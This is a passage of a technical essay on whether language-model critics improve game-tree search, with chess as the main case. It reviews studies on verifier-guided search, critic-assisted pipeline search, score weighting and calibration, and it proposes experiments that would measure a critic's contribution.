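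In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, the search had found a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but the judge ranked it too low to keep. Generating more candidates didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, as expected from the selection effect. However, the comparison with 32 solutions puts search at a disadvantage because it gives credit for a correct answer without requiring anyone to identify it. The test with a single solution, where search was ahead, is closer to game play because a game program has to choose one move.

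One possible remedy is to rely less on the highest score. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the next step of a solution and accepted each proposal with a probability that rose with the judges' scores. A single inflated score could not control the search. They repeated the process several times and chose the final answer by vote. On average, this was more accurate than beam search and the other methods they tested. Monte Carlo tree search already has some of this protection because its exploration bonus directs some visits to moves with lower scores.

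A less accurate judge can also help if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a program that searches for information to answer difficult questions was right 35.7 per cent of the time when it took a majority vote over eight attempts. Weighting the votes by a judge's scores raised this to 45 per cent, but used about 100 extra calls to search tools. Chess has a few problems like this. Anyone who knows the rules can check that a final position is checkmate, however hard it was to find the moves leading there. But deciding whether White is slightly better in a quiet position takes much the same analysis as choosing White's next move, so a judge has no such advantage there.

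## Does adding a critic help, and how can one tell?

A program that adds a language-model critic usually has another evaluator already, so the critic's value depends on more than its accuracy. Even an inaccurate critic could help if its scores reflect things that a piece count leaves out, while a more accurate one could do harm if it mostly repeats the count and uses up time needed for the search. The direct test is to run the same program with and without the critic. Guo and colleagues did not run this test on their chess program, but a recent study did so for a different kind of search.

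### A critic that did worse than random search

*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied search over machine-learning pipelines, not games. A pipeline is a recipe for training a prediction program on a table of data. Each pipeline combined one of eight model types, one of four data transformations and one of three groups of settings, giving 96 in all. The search could try eight and kept the one that did best on validation data. The final measure was AUC on separate test data. AUC is the chance that the trained program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

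The researchers trained and scored all 96 pipelines in advance, then compared four versions of the search on the same stored results:

- no critic, with each pipeline picked at random from those not yet tried;
- a second random search, with different random numbers;
- a real critic, in which a language model reads the results so far, comments on them and names the next pipeline;
- an oracle, which always picks the untried pipeline with the best validation score.

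With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of the eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On the Adult dataset, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The oracle beat random search by less than 0.01 on every dataset, so even a perfect critic would have helped little.

The worst loss depends heavily on the set-up. In another of the paper's experiments, with ten rounds instead of eight, the same model lost only 0.0002 on Adult. With 250 pipelines and 20 rounds, it gained 0.0003. The model ran at temperature zero, so the eight repetitions on Adult may have followed nearly the same path, and one bad path could account for the whole loss. The same critic also helped slightly in choosing a forecasting method and in choosing settings for document retrieval.

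Stronger critics mostly did less harm. The table covers six of the datasets, except for the smallest model, which the researchers tested on four.

| Critic | Datasets where it did worse than random search | Largest loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B | 3 of 4 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 6 | 0.245 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4 of 6 | 0.012 |
| Ministral-14B | 3 of 6 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 6 | 0.007 |
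| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 6 | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 6 | 0.001 |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than a newer one with 8 billion. Du and colleagues chose these six datasets partly because Llama-3.1-8B had done badly on them, which makes the other models look better by comparison. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Random and misleading errors

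To find out which errors matter, Du and colleagues took a search that made good choices and replaced some of them with bad ones. Even replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005. They also tried two kinds of misleading error, picking either the worst untried pipeline or the worst pipeline that differed from the current best in a single component. On the main datasets, these errors lowered AUC by more than 0.01 only when they made up 60 to 90 per cent of the choices. The search still worked with so many errors because one to three good rounds out of eight were usually enough.

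A simple model explains the difference. In each round, the critic does one of three things:

- with probability q it is competent, and its choice is as good as the best of m random picks;
- with probability β it is misleading, and its choice can't beat the best pipeline found so far;
- otherwise it picks at random.

Over T rounds, the critic's choices are worth an average of

T · (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

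random picks. A random search gets T picks, so the critic can improve the expected result only if

q(m − 1) > β.

Suppose q is 0.3, m is 3 and β is 0.3. The left side is 0.6, so the critic meets the condition, and its eight rounds are equivalent to 10.4 random picks on average. It can still do worse than random search if, for example, half of all pipelines are good. A competent round then finds a good one 7/8 of the time, a random round half the time and a misleading round never. This gives the critic a 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4625 chance per round, compared with 0.5 for random search. When good pipelines are this common, choosing the best of three adds too little to make up for the misleading rounds. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Nobody has measured q, m or β for a real critic.

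### Why games are less forgiving

The pipeline search gets a real validation score for everything it tries and keeps the best result so far. Bad advice can waste a round but can't make the program discard a good pipeline, so random errors do little harm. A chess program has no such score until the game ends. It has to choose each move partly by the critic's own scores, so random errors in them can make it choose a worse move. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that tree search with language models works best when a program can reliably check the final answer, for example by running tests on code.

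The critic in the pipeline study also named the next candidate and never scored one, so in game search it would be closer to a pruner than to an evaluator. Its comments and its choice came from the same call to the model, so the experiment tested the two together. The second random search doesn't help separate their effects, because it never used the language model.

The method of comparison does carry over to games. A game experiment can likewise give every version the same candidates and the same budget, and include one version with no critic.

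### Four ways to combine a critic with a piece count

| Method | Evidence from games, with other evaluators | Evidence with a language-model critic |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | Not needed: a hand-written formula is already a sum | One chess program, never tested without its critic |
| Fit a weight for each score | Gains in three games | Used for reasoning problems, not games |
| Call the critic only in some positions | Gain in chess | None found |
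| Search deeper where the scores disagree | Proposed but not tested | None found |

Plain addition, which Guo and colleagues used, gives both scores full weight however reliable they are. Suppose a piece count and a critic both score the whole position, and their errors have standard deviations of 150 and 300 centipawns. If the errors are independent, the error of a simple average has a standard deviation of 168, which is worse than the piece count alone. The best weighted average gives the critic 20 per cent of the weight and reduces the standard deviation to 134. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the critic is zero. A critic that tends to be wrong in the same positions as the piece count may therefore not improve the estimate.

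A programmer can estimate the weights from positions whose results are known. One way is to fit

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a · material + b · critic))),

where a and b are the weights. If the critic has already counted the material, the fit gives the piece count a smaller weight, which corrects the double counting. The weights would need refitting for each new model.

Another way is to try several weights in play, as Lanctot and colleagues did when they mixed playouts with a formula. In Breakthrough, the mix beat playouts alone when the formula had between 10 and 60 per cent of the weight. With a more detailed formula, the best range was 50 to 60 per cent. The program also did better when it carried the formula's scores up the tree by minimax before mixing them in, winning 67.8 per cent of games against a version that gave the same weight to the formula's direct score for each position. A critic's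 scores might also work better if the program stored them separately and carried them up the tree before mixing.

Language-model systems for reasoning problems already use weighted sums. According to Wei and colleagues, AlphaLLM takes a weighted sum of a partial solution's estimated value, a score for its steps and a score for its outcome.

Calling the critic only where it is likely to matter saves time. Stockfish, for example, used its first network only when material was fairly balanced. In tests from August 2020, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, the version with this rule scored 52.5 per cent over 3,168 fast games and 51.6 per cent over 3,200 slower ones. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* reports a gain of about 20 Elo points and a speed increase of up to 10 per cent. Skipping unnecessary calls to a language model would save much more time.

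The program could call the critic only when no capture is pending and the best moves are within, say, 30 centipawns of each other by piece count. But if the critic's scores tend to be 50 centipawns higher than the piece count's, the program will steer towards positions where it calls the critic, just because the scores there are higher.

The fourth method spends more time on positions where the two scores disagree, such as one that the piece count scores at −100 and the critic at +150. The program doesn't have to assume that either score is right. Lanctot and colleagues suggested something similar for playouts and formula scores but left it for future work. *Learning to Stop* (2020) describes a related method for trained networks, which estimates how uncertain a search still is and uses the estimate to decide how long to continue. Disagreement can't reveal an error that both evaluators share,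 and the program has to run the critic before it can compare the two scores.

One could also use an untested critic only to set a new position's starting record, as Baier and Winands did with the formula. Later results would then gradually outweigh the critic's score. This works only if those results come from another source, such as playouts or finished games.

### Scoring the change instead of the position

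Language models are often overconfident when they judge their own work. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, tried to reduce this by asking the critic how much the latest step had changed the situation. Their program, Budget-Aware Value Tree, answers questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. The value starts at 1 and can rise to 10. After each step, the critic receives the previous value and returns a whole number from −4 to +4, which the program adds to that value. According to the prompt, a step that brought no meaningful gain should get −1 or less.

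If the value has not risen, the program tries a different approach. If it has, the program continues along the same line, and at 8 it writes an answer. To choose which state to extend next, it gives each one a weight of

V^(1/r),

where V is the value divided by 10 and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. A state with a value of 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4 at the start, and 16 times as likely when a quarter of the budget is left.

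This study did test the search without its critic. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and the middle of three budgets, a tree search that chose states at random got 21.5 per cent of answers exactly right, averaged over four sets of questions. Adding the critic raised this to 30.9 per cent, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8 per cent. Voting among separate attempts got 26.8 per cent. The critic clearly helped, but no version used ordinary absolute scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether scoring the change made any difference.

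A question-answering program makes progress as it finds information, but a chess player can't improve the true value of a position by moving. The best move keeps the value the same, and other moves may lower it. Adapting the idea to games would therefore mean asking the critic how much value a move loses.

Errors can also build up as the program adds successive changes. If each change has an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 centipawns, the total error after eight plies has a standard deviation of about 141. Moves from the same position share all the earlier errors, so those errors don't affect how the moves are ranked, but the scores of leaves in different branches may no longer be comparable.

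Studies of language models marking prose suggest caution about relative judgements in general. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparing two answers matched human preferences better than scoring each one separately. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that adding irrelevant features to an answer reversed about 35 per cent of comparisons and only 9 per cent of absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale. When asked to compare the answers, the models still picked winners, and often picked differently when asked again. A critic comparing two almost equal chess moves should therefore be allowed to call them equal.

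Recalibrating a model's scores may work as well as asking it for comparisons. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparisons disappeared after recalibration, and attributes that advantage to where the scores fell on the scale, not to a better ordering of the papers.

### An experiment that would isolate the critic

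A researcher could measure what a critic adds to a chess program by running five versions with the same pruner and time limit.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Piece count alone | How well the program plays without a critic |
| Piece count plus critic | Whether the critic is worth the time it takes |
| Piece count plus matched noise | Whether unrelated numbers would have the same effect |
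| Critic alone | Whether the piece count is still needed |
| Trained network | Whether a purpose-built evaluator does better in the same time |

The pruner's candidate moves should be stored and reused, so that every version considers the same moves whenever it reaches the same position. Otherwise, chance differences between the pruner's answers could hide the critic's effect.

The noise version is needed because noise can change how a program plays, for instance by leading it to positions where it has many moves. Having many moves is often an advantage in chess, and a piece count ignores it. To match the noise to the critic, the researcher could collect the critic's scores and shuffle them among positions with the same piece count. Each position should keep its shuffled score if it comes up again, and the program should wait as long as it would for a real answer.

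Giving both versions equal time is the fair test for someone who wants the strongest program, but the version without a critic can then search far more positions. If the version with the critic loses, it won't be clear whether the critic scored positions badly or was too slow. A second set of games with an equal number of leaf scores would separate the two explanations. The experiment should also cover several time limits, since both the Breakthrough formulas and the pipeline critic gave different results with a larger budget.

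The version without a critic should be tuned as thoroughly as the others. Otherwise, a critic can look useful next to a badly tuned piece count when a few changes to the formula would have helped just as much. Lanctot and colleagues, for example, ran three tournaments to find their best Breakthrough program before adding the new method to it.

The main obstacle to telling whether a critic helps is the number of games required. Suppose the critic raises the program's score in a direct match from 50 to 55 per cent. If there are no draws, about 780 games give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 50 critic calls per move, 3 seconds per call and 40 moves, one game takes 100 minutes of critic time, so 780 games played one after another would take 54 days. Smaller gains need many more games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926* records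 a test of a small change to Stockfish's rule for when to use its network. The new version scored 50.3 per cent and needed 36,520 games to pass.

### What to measure

The game score is the most important measure because it reflects both the critic's speed and how its errors affect the search. But it doesn't show why one version won. Three measures that need less computation can help explain the result.

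The most relevant measure is how well the critic ranks sibling moves, which are the moves available in the same position. A researcher can score the position after each move with a reference engine, then record how much value the critic's top-ranked move loses compared with the best one. In the small example tree, choosing B instead of A loses 10 centipawns, while choosing C loses 240. Counting correctly ordered pairs would understate the difference between these two mistakes. The positions should come from real searches, as Aguilar Martín recommends.

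A critic is well calibrated if its percentages match actual results. In positions where it gives White an expected score of 70 per cent, White should score about 70 per cent. If White scores only 60, the program can correct the critic's scores with a fitted curve. This won't fix positions ranked in the wrong order, but it helps when the program averages the scores or combines them with a piece count.

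The third measure is consistency between equivalent positions, which language models often lack.

### Checking a critic when there is no strong engine

A match between two versions of a program needs only the rules of the game, so most of the experiment above would work for a newly invented game. The two versions can play each other before the program's first real game, as in the tournaments that Lehrach and colleagues ran. The match shows which version is stronger, but it doesn't measure how well either one judges positions.

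Final results provide a rough check on the critic's scores. The program records the critic's forecast for one position in each game and compares it with the outcome. Using several positions from one game would add less information than their number suggests, because they share a result. If the critic gives one side a 70 per cent chance in 100 such positions, the standard error of the actual win rate is about 4.6 percentage points, enough to detect a large bias but not a small one. The results also depend on the players. If both always overlook a winning plan, a critic that fails to account for it will appear accurate in their games.

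A developer can check the critic exactly on positions near the end of a game, because a program can search every line to the finish. The tree searches in Lanctot and colleagues' experiments already marked positions as proven wins or losses when they could, with almost no extra computation. The developer could store the critic's scores for these positions and compare them with the proven results. Late positions are often simpler than early ones, so accurate scores there don't guarantee accurate scores in the opening. Repeating the check two, four and six plies further back would show how quickly the errors grow.

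Many games also have symmetries, like those of chess, that give pairs of positions with equal values. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* adds two tests that don't depend on the shape of the board. If a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same value before and after it. By the minimax rule, the value should also stay the same after the best move. The second test compares a critic's score for a position with the best of its scores for the positions that can follow. The forced-move test is cleaner because it involves no choice among noisy scores.

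Random samples can make a critic look safer than it is. When researchers used a program to look for chess positions the engine Leela Chess Zero scored inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling. A developer should therefore also run these tests on the positions the search selects.
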